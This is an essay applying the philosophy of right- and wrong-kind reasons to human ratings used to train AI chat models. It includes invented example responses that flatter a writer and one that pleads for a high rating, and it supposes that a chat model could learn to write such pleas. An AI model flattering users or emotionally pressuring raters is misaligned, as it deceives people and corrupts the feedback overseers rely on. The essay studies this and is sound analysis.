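# Object-given and state-given reasons as a test for human ratings of AI responses

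## Human ratings and reasons of the wrong kind

Companies that build AI chat models train them partly on human judgements. A rater reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and the developer uses many such picks to steer the model towards the kind of response people prefer. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works only so far as the picks carry information about the responses. They often do, as when a rater prefers a response because it is accurate. But she may also prefer it because someone pays her to, because it flatters her, or because it came first on the screen.

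Philosophers who study value have a similar difficulty, which they call the wrong-kind-of-reasons problem. Some of them hold that for a thing to be good is for there to be reasons to favour it. But there can be excellent reasons to favour a worthless thing, such as a threat from someone who will punish you if you don't. These philosophers therefore need a way to tell the reasons that bear on a thing's value from the reasons that don't, and they have proposed several since about 2000. If we know why a rater chose as she did, we can also use each proposal to test whether her reason bears on how good the response is. The best-known proposal is Derek Parfit's distinction between reasons given by an attitude's object and reasons given by the state of having the attitude. A brief search found no published work that applies it to ratings of AI responses, so the steps from the philosophy to ratings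 are this report's inferences.

### From a choice to a reward

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives the usual reason for asking raters to compare responses: it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He cautions that the chosen response is only better than the alternative on offer, and that both may be wrong.

Some interfaces collect more than a choice between two responses. In early work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. They could also leave notes on the conversation. The researchers reduced the ratings to a binary signal, chosen or rejected, before training.

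The next step is to fit a reward model. This is a model that takes a request and a response and returns a single number, and the developer adjusts it until its numbers predict the raters' choices. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it as follows. Suppose each response has some positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the total:

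P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Now write each strength as p = e^r, so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative. Divide top and bottom by e^r(A), and the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5. Only the difference matters: add ten to every score and every prediction stays the same.

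Fitting means minimising a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the recorded pairs. The penalty is small when the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one. Take a single pair in isolation, and suppose that 100 raters compare A with B and 70 pick A. Writing d for the difference in scores, the average penalty is −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d), which is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7. Solving for d gives

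d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

An even split would give a difference of zero, and a 90% preference a difference of about 2.2.

Response A can get 70 of 100 votes in more than one way. Perhaps 70 raters checked the facts and found that A had them right. Or perhaps 40 raters were tired and picked whichever response came first, which was A, while the other 60 paid attention, found neither response better, and split evenly. The reward difference is 0.85 in both cases. The developer then uses the scores as rewards, and training pushes the chat model equally hard in both cases towards responses that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

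Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". In the later *Lecture 8*, he says that a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the rater's psychology and culture, the interface she used, and the effect of how the comparison was framed. He also cites Amartya Sen's 1973 criticism of economists who infer people's preferences from their choices, since a choice is not the same thing as a preference. Likewise, a rater's approval, meaning her favourable attitude to a response, can differ from her rating, meaning the act of choosing or scoring that the system records, as when she approves of B but chooses A.

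### Value as what merits approval

The philosophical problem starts from the fitting-attitude account of value, on which a thing is valuable if a favourable attitude to it is fitting, or has reasons of the right kind behind it. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2004) traces the account back to Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1889 that the good is what one can love with a love that is correct. In 1947, A. C. Ewing defined "good" as "fitting object of a pro attitude", meaning any favourable attitude, such as liking, desire, admiration or approval. T. M. Scanlon revived the approach in 1998 in terms of reasons. On his version, a valuable thing has other properties, such as being pleasant or informative, that give people reason to respond to it favourably.

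The account is appealing partly because it makes value less mysterious. If something's being valuable just consists in there being reasons to care about it, we need no further explanation of why valuable things deserve care.

The word "fitting" matters a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* contrasts the account with a simpler view, dispositionalism, on which the funny is whatever amuses normal people in standard conditions. On the fitting-attitude account most people can laugh at something that isn't funny, since to call a joke funny is to endorse the laughter, and a prediction of laughter endorses nothing. A reward model sits on the dispositional side of this line. It estimates what raters will pick. Whether they had good reason to pick it is a separate matter, and a developer who wants better responses cares about that as well. (She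 need not hold any theory of value to have this problem.)

Two short examples, both quoted by Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, show a problem with the account. In the first, from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, you have a rich and generous but touchy friend who will stop being generous if he suspects you of envying his possessions. That is a good reason not to envy him, but it has no bearing on whether his possessions are enviable. You might also think it mean to be pained by a friend's good fortune, which is a second good reason not to envy him but doesn't make his possessions any less enviable.

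In the other example, from Roger Crisp, an evil demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a certain saucer of mud. You now have a very strong reason to prefer the mud, though the threat hasn't made the mud any better.

The touchy friend gives you a reason not to hold an attitude that its object merits, while the demon gives you a reason to hold one that its object doesn't merit. Both patterns can occur in ratings. A reason like the friend's would lower the score of a good response, and a reason like the demon's would raise the score of a bad one.

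Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think a defender of the account can't save it by replying that the mud has indirect value, on the grounds that without the mud there would be no pain-sparing preference to have. People can hope for and desire things that don't exist, so the attitude doesn't always need the object. If the saucer had never existed, you would not be in this predicament. The account is also meant to cover value for a thing's own sake, which indirect usefulness cannot supply.

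The problem also arises without demons. A hedonist thinks that pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake. She may notice that people who pursue only pleasure get less of it, and conclude that she has reason to care about knowledge or freedom for their own sakes, even though she thinks neither has that kind of value. Or suppose that parents ought to cherish their children however unworthy the children turn out to be. Their reason is a duty, which need not rest on any benefit of cherishing.

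Because the cases vary so much, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen ask for "a general and noncircular method" of telling the two kinds of reason apart. The method has to be general because a list of exceptions won't work. If we exclude threats, the demon can offer a reward, and if we exclude rewards too, the hedonist and the parents remain. It has to be noncircular because the account is meant to explain value in terms of reasons of the right kind. If "the right kind" then means "the kind that bears on value", the explanation won't help a reader who doesn't already know what value is. David Wiggins, who defends the account, accepts the circle because he thinks explaining value through people's sentiments is still informative. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object to the circle, and they finish their article unsure whether anyone can solve the problem.

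A circular test for ratings would be worse than uninformative, because anyone who could apply it would not need the ratings. Suppose an auditor discards ratings made for bad reasons, and identifies the bad reasons by checking which response is really better. She could use the results of that check instead of the ratings.

Wrong-kind reasons are harder to detect in ratings than in the philosophers' examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fitting attitudes observes that Crisp's case poses no real danger of confusion, because nobody would mistake a demon's threat for a fact about the quality of mud. According to the entry, the worrying cases are subtler ones in which the wrong-kind reason is itself a property of the object, like the cruelty of a joke. But readers can dismiss the demon's threat only because Crisp tells them about it. A rating usually comes without the rater's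 reasons, so a reason that would be obviously irrelevant if disclosed can still shift the reward.

### Justifying reasons, moving reasons and causes

"Her reason for choosing A" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* starts from a distinction most philosophers accept, between normative and motivating reasons. A normative (or justifying) reason favours an action, roughly as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge it. A motivating (or moving) reason is what the person herself takes to favour the action and is guided by. The distinction also applies to attitudes.

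The same consideration can both justify an action and motivate it, as when someone eats more spinach because they need iron (Alvarez 2008). Beliefs and desires can also explain an action that nothing justifies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of justification and explanation, a man called Galahad labours at a pointless activity because he mistakenly thinks it will serve his indefensible ends.

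A rating can also have a cause that is not a reason at all. For example, a rater at the end of a long shift clicks on the first response she sees. The order of the responses explains her click, but she doesn't take the order to count in favour of anything, and she may not know that it affected her.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen use "reasons" to mean justifying reasons, and they say explicitly that these don't depend on what anyone believes. A response's accuracy is a reason to approve of it even if no rater has noticed it. Sorting ratings by the kind of reason that moved the rater therefore doesn't reliably separate correct ratings from incorrect ones. Suppose response A is accurate, response B is not, and a rater picks A purely for the money. Her rating is correct by luck, because A's accuracy is a right-kind reason to approve of it but played no part in her choice. An auditor who deletes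 the rating for its bad motive deletes a correct label. Suppose instead that a rater carefully picks B because she wrongly believes it is the accurate one. Accuracy is the right kind of reason, so a test that sorts reasons by kind will not catch her mistake.

So a developer could want to know either whether there are good reasons to approve of the response or what moved this rater to choose it. The fitting-attitude account is about the first question, while most complaints about bad ratings, such as that raters are careless or game the pay scheme, are about the second.

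### What a usable test needs

A philosophical test can work in theory and still be useless to someone with a table of ratings, so it seems reasonable to require that the test meet four conditions.

1. It applies to what developers record. Philosophers sort reasons for attitudes, whereas the record holds an act, usually boiled down to "chosen" and "rejected". A test that works only on attitudes needs some further step from the act to the attitude behind it.
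2. It needs only information that someone can collect. The texts of the responses qualify, and so do the order in which they appeared, the instructions, the pay scheme and what the rater writes when asked for her reasons. Her actual state of mind does not.
3. It does not presuppose which responses are good. This is the demand for noncircularity again, with the auditor in place of the philosopher.
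4. It gives the right verdict in cases on which everyone agrees.

Conditions 3 and 4 are compatible, even though agreeing on a case means already knowing the answer. The agreed cases help someone decide whether to trust the test, but applying the test doesn't depend on them. Similarly, someone might check a thermometer in ice water before relying on it elsewhere, and the known temperature of the ice water plays no part in later readings.

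On the second condition, researchers already collect written feedback as well as choices. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) gathered people's explanations of why they liked or disliked AI responses on political issues. A language model then identified which reasons from a list appeared in each explanation; the final list of common reasons for liking a response has 25 entries. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares the preferences people state with what they reward in AI responses, sorts written feedback by its wording. It splits comments at words like "but" and "however", and counts phrases such as "too vague" or "more detail" as requests for a longer response. Developers can use such data to learn what raters say influenced them. This is useful, but raters can be wrong about their motives or keep quiet about them, and a rater who picked the first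 response automatically has no reason to report.

### Seven cases

The cases below are invented examples for trying out each test. In all of them, a rater compares two responses, A and B.

A user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest. Response A gives about 70 °C and response B gives 100 °C. The rater knows that the boiling point falls with altitude, and she picks A because it is right.

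In the bonus case, the company pays the rater extra whenever her choice matches the majority's. She has no view about which response is better, but she expects most raters to choose the longer one, A, so she picks it. The bonus rewards her for recording A, whether or not she likes it. Her situation is a little different from that of Crisp's victim, who has to prefer the mud and could not escape by saying that he does.

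In the plea case, responses A and B are equally good, except that A ends with a plea claiming that its author will suffer if A gets a low rating. The rater feels sorry for the author and picks A. Her reason resembles the one given by the demon's threat, except that the harm would fall on someone else and the threat is part of the text she is rating.

A rater may choose a response because it flatters her. For example, a rater who has written a short story asks for criticism. In response A, the AI tells her she has a rare gift. In response B, it correctly points out that the ending makes no sense. She picks A because she enjoys the praise. Lambert lists this sort of flattery among the known biases in preference data, and mentions an open question about whether the person who writes a request should also rate the responses.

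A rater whose dog has died asks the model for comfort. Response A consoles her, and response B explains the disease that killed the dog. She picks A because reading it made her feel better.

A user asks for a joke. Response A is very funny but cruel, and response B is harmless but flat. The rater finds A funnier, but she picks B because she thinks it would be wrong to laugh at A. Her reason counts against the favourable attitude, as in the touchy friend case, but it is moral rather than prudential.

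The tired rater. At the end of a long shift the rater picks whichever response comes first. On this occasion that is A.

Four of the seven cases are agreed cases in the sense of the fourth condition. Accuracy is a reason of the right kind when someone has asked a factual question. The bonus and the plea are reasons of the wrong kind, and the tired rater has no reason of either kind. Misclassifying any of these cases would be a serious objection to a test.

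Philosophers still disagree about whether offensiveness makes a joke less funny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fitting attitudes, Berys Gaut holds that viciousness always makes a joke less funny, while others, including Jacobson, hold that it only makes the joke's humour morally awkward to enjoy. A test that settles the case therefore takes a side in this dispute. Even if Jacobson is right about funniness, a rater who has to pick the better response, rather than the funnier one, may have good reason to count the cruelty against the joke.

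Whether response A flatters the rater or comforts her, she picks it because something in the text made her feel good. Yet most people would say that consolation makes A a better answer to a request for comfort, while praise doesn't make A a better answer to a request for criticism. A test that excludes all preferences based on pleasant feelings would exclude comfort along with flattery, and a test that accepts any preference based on a feature of the response would accept both.

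## Reasons given by the response and reasons given by approving it

Flattery and comfort both please the rater, so a developer can't tell from her pleasure whether she was right to prefer the response. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) leaves feelings aside and asks what kinds of facts provide reasons for desires. He calls a reason to have a desire object-given if it is "provided by facts about this desire's object", and state-given if it is provided by facts "not about what we want, but about having this desire".

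If mud is good for your skin, you have an object-given reason to want it, even if you want it only as a means. If Crisp's demon will hurt you unless you want the mud, you have a state-given reason, because wanting it keeps you safe. Parfit allows that reasons of either kind can be intrinsic or instrumental, so a reason isn't state-given just because it concerns something useful. This matters for AI responses because people mostly want them as a means to something else.

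Parfit was instead arguing against theories on which all reasons for acting come from desires, because he thought they could not explain our reasons for having those desires. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that he endorsed Scanlon's account of value in the same paper but never used the distinction to defend it. Other philosophers have used the distinction this way. Schroeder (2012), in *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, calls it by far the most prevalent theory of how right-kind and wrong-kind reasons differ, but argues against it. Gertken and Kiesewetter, in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, list it with four rivals and conclude that none of the five has gained wide acceptance.

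Christian Piller draws a parallel distinction between content-related and attitude-related reasons. His 2001 version counts a reason as content-related if it refers to some "appropriate feature" of the attitude's content. Hieronymi (2005) quotes this version in *The Wrong Kind of Reason* and objects that the word "appropriate" leaves it imprecise. Piller (2006) gives a more precise definition in *Kinds of Practical Reasons*, where a reason is content-related if you can specify it without mentioning the attitude it is a reason for. For example, you can say that eating an apple is healthy without mentioning that you want to eat it. But if you want to eat the apple because you want to want it, you can't give your reason without mentioning the wanting.

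Piller illustrates the difference with a story from Amartya Sen. Two boys find a large apple and a small one. The polite boy tells the other to choose, then complains when the other takes the large apple. Asked which he would have taken, the polite boy says the small one, which is the one he got, so his complaint is puzzling. Piller explains that the polite boy would have preferred the small apple because preferring it is polite, and politeness is a feature of the preference. Being handed the small apple is neither polite nor impolite, so only the size matters in that case.

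This suggests asking a rater both which response she would pick and which she would rather receive if someone else picked. In the bonus case, she picks A but wouldn't mind which one she received. A difference like this between her answers is some evidence that she based her choice on something about the act of picking.

Piller thinks attitude-related reasons are good reasons, which must be weighed against content-related ones and sometimes outweigh them. In *Content-Related and Attitude-Related Reasons for Preferences* (2006), he argues for them in the case of preferences, the attitude closest to what a rater expresses when she compares two responses. If he is right, the rater who picks A for the bonus may be doing what she has most reason to do, though the developer can still object that her reason has nothing to do with A.

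### Sorting a rater's reasons

To apply the distinction, one first identifies the consideration for which the rater chose the response. It counts as a right-kind reason if it is a fact about the response, and as a wrong-kind reason if it is a fact about approving of the response.

The second step needs a small change before it applies to ratings. Hieronymi argues that the distinction doesn't apply to ordinary actions such as turning left, because every reason for turning left bears on the same question of whether to turn left. Clicking on A is also an ordinary action. The simplest change is to treat the click as a report that the rater approves of A, and to group rewards for making the report with rewards for approving.

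In the Everest case, the rater chose A because it gives the right boiling point, which counts as the right kind of reason because it is a fact about the response. In the bonus case, she chose A because choosing it would earn her money. That is a fact about choosing, so it counts as the wrong kind of reason. The tired rater has no consideration to name, so the procedure correctly stops at the first step.

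These verdicts depend on how someone fills in the first step. The rater in the bonus case expected most people to choose the longer response. If an auditor asks why she picked A, she could truthfully say "because it's longer", which is a fact about the response. She could also say that most raters would pick it, or that picking it would pay. All three answers belong to the same chain of thought, but only the last reveals the bonus. The auditor could keep asking why each consideration counted, but may then go past the useful answer. A rater who picked A for its accuracy might say, if pressed, that she cares about accuracy because she wants to do her job well, which is a fact about her rating.

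The plea is harder to classify because the rater's reason can be described in two ways that both seem fair. The reason could be that A contains a plea, which is a fact about A, or that giving A a low rating would hurt someone, which is a fact about rating A.

Whether the plea gives the rater a reason also depends on whether it is true. Parfit says that if he falsely believes his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to jump and only thinks he has. If nobody will suffer from a low rating, the rater is in the same position, because the plea moved her but gave her no justifying reason of either kind.

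Schroeder finds a further gap in the idea that right-kind reasons "bear on the object" of an attitude. Evidence that you will go to the beach is the right kind of reason to believe that you will go, but not to intend to go, even though the belief and the intention may well have the same object, that you go to the beach. So a right-kind reason has to bear on the object in the right way, and the theory still needs an account of what that way is. Similarly, the fact that a response is hilarious is a good reason to be amused by it, but a poor reason to approve of it if the user asked how much of a drug to take. A rater who picks a dosage answer because it made her laugh passes the two-step procedure, since its being funny is a fact about the response.

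Schroeder's main objection is that some right-kind reasons don't bear on the object. Suppose he is deciding whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow, and he expects better information before he has to make up his mind. That is a good reason to form neither intention yet, but it isn't a reason to drive or to stay. Similarly, a rater who is about to receive a table of boiling points could have good reason to approve of neither response until it arrives. Her reason is about when she will get evidence, and the two-step procedure doesn't account for reasons of that kind. Many interfaces don't accommodate them either. The early Anthropic scale had no midpoint, so a rater who sensibly had no preference yet still had to record one.

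### The twin of every reason

A more basic objection is that facts about approving a response can always be redescribed as facts about the response. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the general argument, which applies to the bonus as follows.

1. Approving of response A has a property P: it earns a bonus.
2. It follows that A has a corresponding property P′: A is such that approving of it earns a bonus.
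3. P provides a state-given reason to approve of A. But P′ is a property of A, and it counts in favour of approving of A just as strongly.
4. So the state-given reason has an object-given twin.

The argument works for any P, so every state-given reason has a corresponding object-given reason. It also works in reverse. If A is accurate, then approving of A has the property of being directed at something accurate, so A's accuracy is also a fact about approving. Every consideration therefore belongs to both groups, and sorting them is pointless.

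A natural reply is that the bonus is really a fact about approving, however we phrase it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen ask how we could tell. If we call P the basic property when the value lies in the approval, and P′ the basic one when it lies in the response, the test becomes circular, because we would need to know whether the response is valuable before we could sort the reasons.

They also consider a version of the reply that avoids the circle. P′ looks like a Cambridge property, one that a thing has only because of facts about something else, such as being five kilometres north of an unselfish person. Sydney Shoemaker proposed distinguishing genuine properties from these by whether they have, or are, causal powers. Approving of A makes the company pay out, and A's being such that approving of it would have this effect seems to cause nothing further. If only genuine properties provide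 right-kind reasons, the twins disappear and the bonus is a wrong-kind reason again.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find this attractive but doubt the criterion, since abstract objects such as numbers have properties but no causal powers. Jonas Olson adds that a theory of value is easy to attack if it depends on a contentious theory of properties.

Ratings add a difficulty that the philosophers' examples don't show. According to response A, water boils at about 70 °C on the summit of Everest. This is accurate because the air there is thin, and if the air became as dense as it is at sea level, A would become false with no change in its wording. So accuracy also seems to be a property that A has because of something else, in this case a mountain. Both accuracy and P′ can have effects in much the same way. A climber who relies on A will cook her rice for long enough, and raters who know that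 approving of A pays will click on it. It therefore isn't obvious how a causal criterion could include accuracy and exclude the bonus, and a test that excludes accuracy fails the easiest of the agreed cases.

### The demon who wants to be admired

Even if someone found a clear way to separate facts about the object from facts about the attitude, an example from Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen would still cause trouble. In their variation on Crisp's case, the demon threatens to punish you unless you admire *him* instead of the mud. You have a strong reason to admire him, but it is the wrong kind, because making the threat doesn't make him admirable.

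His readiness to punish people who don't admire him is a real feature of him, with causal powers. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say it is, if anything, more robust than the matching property of your admiration, and they call it a "clear-cut object-given reason". So an object-given reason can be of the wrong kind, however carefully we distinguish object-given from state-given reasons.

Here, the thing you have to favour is also the source of the threat, whereas in the original case the threat came from something other than the saucer of mud you had to favour.

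The plea has the same structure as the second demon case. The rater has to judge response A, and A includes a statement of what will happen if she judges it harshly. The plea is as much a part of the text as the boiling point is part of the Everest answer. It also has causal powers, since it changed her choice. Although the harm would fall on someone else, the plea doesn't make A a better answer. If the auditor describes the rater's reason as the plea in A, which is the most natural description, the reason passes the procedure.

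This mistake could be an expensive one. A reward model has no access to the pay scheme, so a bonus affects what it learns only through features of the text that go along with the bonus, such as length. A plea is already in the text. If raters often give in to pleas, a reward model can learn to score pleas highly, and the chat model can then learn to write them. The procedure would therefore be least reliable for reasons that training can pick up directly. (Flattery is in the text as well.)

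### Leaving the attitude out of the explanation

Olson's 2004 proposal deals with both the twins and the demon. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen set it out and reply to it in *Buck-passing and the right kind of reasons* (2006). Olson takes from John Broome the idea that a reason to do something explains why you ought to do it. You can therefore state a reason for an attitude in a sentence such as "You ought to admire her because she is courageous." On Olson's test, the reason is of the right kind only if the clause after "because" avoids "any reference whatsoever to properties of the attitude in question". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find this wording hard to interpret, but they take it to mean that the clause must not mention the attitude. That reading makes the test similar to Piller's criterion.

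"She is courageous" passes the test because it doesn't mention admiring her. "The demon will punish us unless we admire him" fails, even though it is about the demon, because it mentions admiring him. The property P′ also fails, because you can't describe A as being such that approving of it earns a bonus without mentioning approval.

"Approving of A would be approving of something accurate" fails the test because it mentions approval, but the same reason can be given without mentioning approval, by saying that A is accurate. A complete explanation of the bonus as a reason has to mention approval. "Because she needs the money" doesn't mention it, but also doesn't explain why she ought to approve of A rather than B until someone adds that approving of A pays.

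Olson's test gives the right result in all four agreed cases if we again count mentioning the rating as mentioning the approval. The accurate answer passes and the bonus fails. The plea also fails, because its complete explanation mentions the rating: someone will suffer if A gets a low one. The tired rater has no reason to put after "because".

The test also excludes some good reasons. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen describe someone who is admirable for her character and doesn't care whether anyone admires her. Her indifference would not make her admirable by itself, but it can make her more admirable. So it is a right-kind reason for admiration, even though it mentions admiration. In a second example, which they credit to Broome, a person who responds to love with love may be lovable partly for that reason, and for his own sake, apart from how nice it is to be loved back. Hieronymi similarly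 considers the view that you ought to love, romantically, only people who respond well to your love. She says a general formula about reasons shouldn't rule that view out, whether or not it is right.

Olson could narrow the ban to references to the particular attitude at issue, such as your admiration for this person today, and allow references to admiration in general. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that wrong-kind reasons often refer to attitudes in general too. For example, the hedonist's reason to care about knowledge for its own sake is that this type of caring tends to bring pleasure, and the narrower ban would allow that reason.

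An anonymous referee suggested a different repair, which allows a reason to mention the attitude as long as it derives from a reason that doesn't. Indifference to admiration might count only because it shows modesty, but being modest partly means not caring much about praise, so the underlying reason still refers to admiration. Responding to love with love might count only because it shows an ability to love, but that ability is probably too common to make anyone especially lovable. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen conclude that we can't be sure of finding a suitable underlying reason in every case.

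A similar case arises in ratings when a response tells the writer of a short story that her ending fails, although praise would have been more likely to win her approval. A rater might reasonably count this in the response's favour, but to explain why, the rater has to mention the approval that the response put at risk. Even the shorter explanation "It's honest" implicitly involves approval, because part of honesty is not shading the truth to please people.

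Suppose a company asks for a sample of emotional manipulation to train its staff to recognise the technique. Response A ends with a plea that makes the rater want to give it a high rating. The plea's effect on her approval is what the user asked for, so it is a good reason to prefer A. Hieronymi describes a similar case about belief. You are hiring someone to run your propaganda campaign, and one candidate has arranged things so that it would be good for you to believe she is the best person for the job. Her success in arranging this may be evidence that she is. More generally, Hieronymi argues that a consideration can bear on both the value of an attitude and the attitude's object, so the two groups of reasons overlap.

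These exceptions are rare for most requests, so Olson's test could still be useful as a first filter. Raters could write down their reasons, and an auditor, or a language model like the one that sorted people's explanations in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, could flag every explanation that mentions payment, scores or what other raters will choose. Someone would then check whether the request makes the reference to approval relevant in each flagged case. The test won't catch a rater who wants the bonus but writes "A is more detailed", which she may even believe.

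### Features that a response has on its own

An older idea, going back to G. E. Moore, is that a thing's value for its own sake can't depend on its surroundings. If so, only a thing's internal features, those it has independently of its relations to other things, provide right-kind reasons to favour it for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen note that this would exclude every wrong-kind reason mentioned so far. Whether wanting the mud protects you depends on the demon's plans, and whether caring about knowledge brings pleasure depends on human psychology. Even the demon's threat against those who don't admire him concerns how he would treat other people.

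One drawback of the restriction is that it covers only the value a thing has for its own sake. Most AI responses are more like tools than works of art, and a tool is valuable because of what it does, which is a relation between the tool and other things.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen consider a second drawback more serious. Some things seem valuable for their own sake because of their relations to other things. A dress that belonged to Princess Diana may have a value that an identical dress lacks. A Fabergé egg deserves more appreciation if it is the only one of its kind. They even suggest that a life may be worth valuing for its own sake partly because it is useful to others.

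Restricting the reasons given by a response to its internal features doesn't work for ratings. "About 70 °C" is a good answer to the question of when water boils on the summit of Everest and a bad answer to the same question about a beach, though the words are identical. Accuracy is a relation between the response and the world, and relevance is a relation between the response and the request. Raters who had to ignore both could still judge spelling, length, tone and whether the response contradicts itself. They could also be moved by the wording of a plea in the response, since the wording is internal even though the harm it describes is not. The restriction would therefore exclude accuracy, which is the best reason to approve an accurate answer, and might still let the plea influence the rating.

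A defender can try to enlarge the object. In a footnote, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen consider the view that, strictly speaking, the fact that the dress belonged to Diana has value, and the dress itself never does. Her ownership is internal to that fact. Michael Zimmerman has defended a view of this kind, which Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue against in other papers. Parfit's remarks on desire point in a similar direction, since he says that when we want a bottle of wine, we more accurately want to own or drink it.

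On this idea, the rater would be approving of A's being given in answer to this request, which makes relevance internal. To make accuracy internal as well, we would have to include the conditions on Everest in the object. But if we can include those, we can also include the pay scheme, and then the bonus becomes internal too. The obvious way to decide which surroundings belong to the object is to ask which of them affect how good the response is, and that makes the test circular again.

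### Hiding where a response came from

A developer can apply a weaker version of the restriction by hiding from raters which model or company produced each response. The source of a response is a relational feature, like the ownership of Diana's dress, and hiding it leaves the other relations in place. The rater still sees the request, so she can judge relevance, and she can still look up the boiling point of water on Everest.

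Examples in Heuer's *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons* (2018) suggest that removing the source, unlike removing the bonus, loses something, even if both are wrong-kind reasons. You may want a computer because it got good reviews, or admire a medical researcher because a friend who understands the field tells you that her work is brilliant. These are sensible grounds, and you can reason from them to the attitude. But the reviews aren't what makes the computer good, so Heuer argues that the fitting-attitude account has to class such grounds as reasons of the wrong kind, even though they are good evidence.

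A reliable model's name, like a good review, is evidence of quality. A rater who can't check the boiling point herself can reasonably trust the model that is usually right. Under the two-step procedure, her reason counts as object-given, because which model wrote the response is a fact about the response. So hiding the source removes a reason that Parfit's distinction would not rule out.

Whether hiding the model's name from raters is worthwhile depends on what the developer needs. A rater who can't check the facts will probably judge less well without the name. But the developer already knows which model wrote each response and can take that model's record into account without asking raters. A rating based on that record gives the developer no new information, and it may hide an error by a usually reliable model.

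Hiding the source has a practical advantage over all the philosophical versions because it happens before the rater chooses, so nobody has to find out afterwards what influenced her. That also limits it to considerations that a developer can remove without changing the response. The company could likewise drop the bonus. It could also delete the plea before any rater reads it, but someone would first have to decide that the plea isn't part of what makes the answer good.

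## Reasons for approving, reasons for wanting to approve, and the question the rater answers

Philosophers who look for a mark of wrong-kind reasons usually grant that the demon's threat is a reason to favour the mud. Allan Gibbard, Parfit and John Skorupski think it is only a reason to *want* to favour the mud and to try to bring yourself to favour it. On this view, a bonus could give a rater reason to want to approve of response A without giving her any reason to approve of it.

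Gertken and Kiesewetter call this position scepticism about wrong-kind reasons. If the sceptics are right, the fitting-attitude account does not need to be revised. Crisp's mud example seemed to be a counterexample only because there seemed to be a strong reason to prefer something worthless, and the sceptics deny that there is such a reason.

### Wanting to have an attitude

Parfit says that state-given reasons for a desire are "better regarded as object-given reasons to want to have it". Suppose you know that you face torture tomorrow. You would have a better evening if you wanted to be tortured, because you could look forward to it. So you have reason to make yourself want this, if you can. But Parfit thinks it would still be irrational to want torture for its own sake, and he calls making yourself want it a case of "rational irrationality".

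Gibbard gives the opposite case. Cleopatra has ordered an unjust execution, so it makes sense for her courtier to be angry with her. But being angry with the queen is bad for a courtier. Gibbard says it is rational for him to be angry and also rational for him to want not to be. He thinks it can likewise be rational to believe something and rational to want not to believe it.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen complain that Gibbard and Parfit offer only intuitions here, and say they don't share those intuitions. Later sceptics have an argument, which Gertken and Kiesewetter set out using a principle of Joseph Raz's. The principle is that a fact is a reason to do something only if people can do it for that reason. You can't admire a demon for the reason that he will torture you if you don't. For that reason, you can only want to admire him or take steps such as visiting a hypnotist. So the threat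 is a reason to want to admire him and to visit the hypnotist, but not to admire him.

By the same argument, a rater can't approve of A for the bonus. She can easily click on A for the bonus, though, since clicking is an action and people do most of their actions for some benefit. Parfit's critics would say that the rater has the wrong kind of reason for approving, whereas a sceptic would say that she may not approve of A at all and that her click only looks like a report of approval.

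### The courtier's conflicting feelings

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson think scepticism has an unacceptable result. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen restate their objection, replacing the original example with Gibbard's courtier, who endorses both being angry with the queen and wanting not to be angry. If he could feel exactly what he endorses feeling, he would be angry, which would do him some harm, and he would wish in vain that he weren't. It seems odd that a person whose feelings were all as they should be would end up like this.

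Persson, in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, a 2007 defence of the sceptical view, replies that the wish probably wouldn't be in vain. If the courtier badly wants not to be angry, he will try not to think about the execution, and his anger will fade, as unwelcome feelings often do when people treat them this way. This sensibly describes what the courtier would do, but D'Arms and Jacobson were asking what he has reason to feel. A sceptic could also accept the conflict. The courtier's anger is a response to the injustice, while his wish not to be angry is a response to the danger, and attitudes with different objects can conflict.

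The rater who finds a cruel joke funny is in much the same position as the courtier. The joke amuses her, but she wishes it didn't because of what she thinks of people who laugh at such things.

### Rewards for attitudes and rewards for actions

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's second objection is that we have reasons to do things that have good effects, so we should also have reasons to hold attitudes that have good effects. The two cases look alike, so the sceptic needs to explain why they differ.

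They add that Parfit's phrase "rational irrationality" fits a different sort of case, such as Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. In the puzzle, you will receive a large sum tomorrow morning if by then you intend to drink a toxin in the afternoon. You will have the money before it is time to drink, so you have a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. The reward is for a state that leads to an irrational act. The demon, by contrast, rewards people for desiring the mud. He doesn't reward them for wanting or trying to desire it, so it is strange to say that he gives them reasons only to want and try to.

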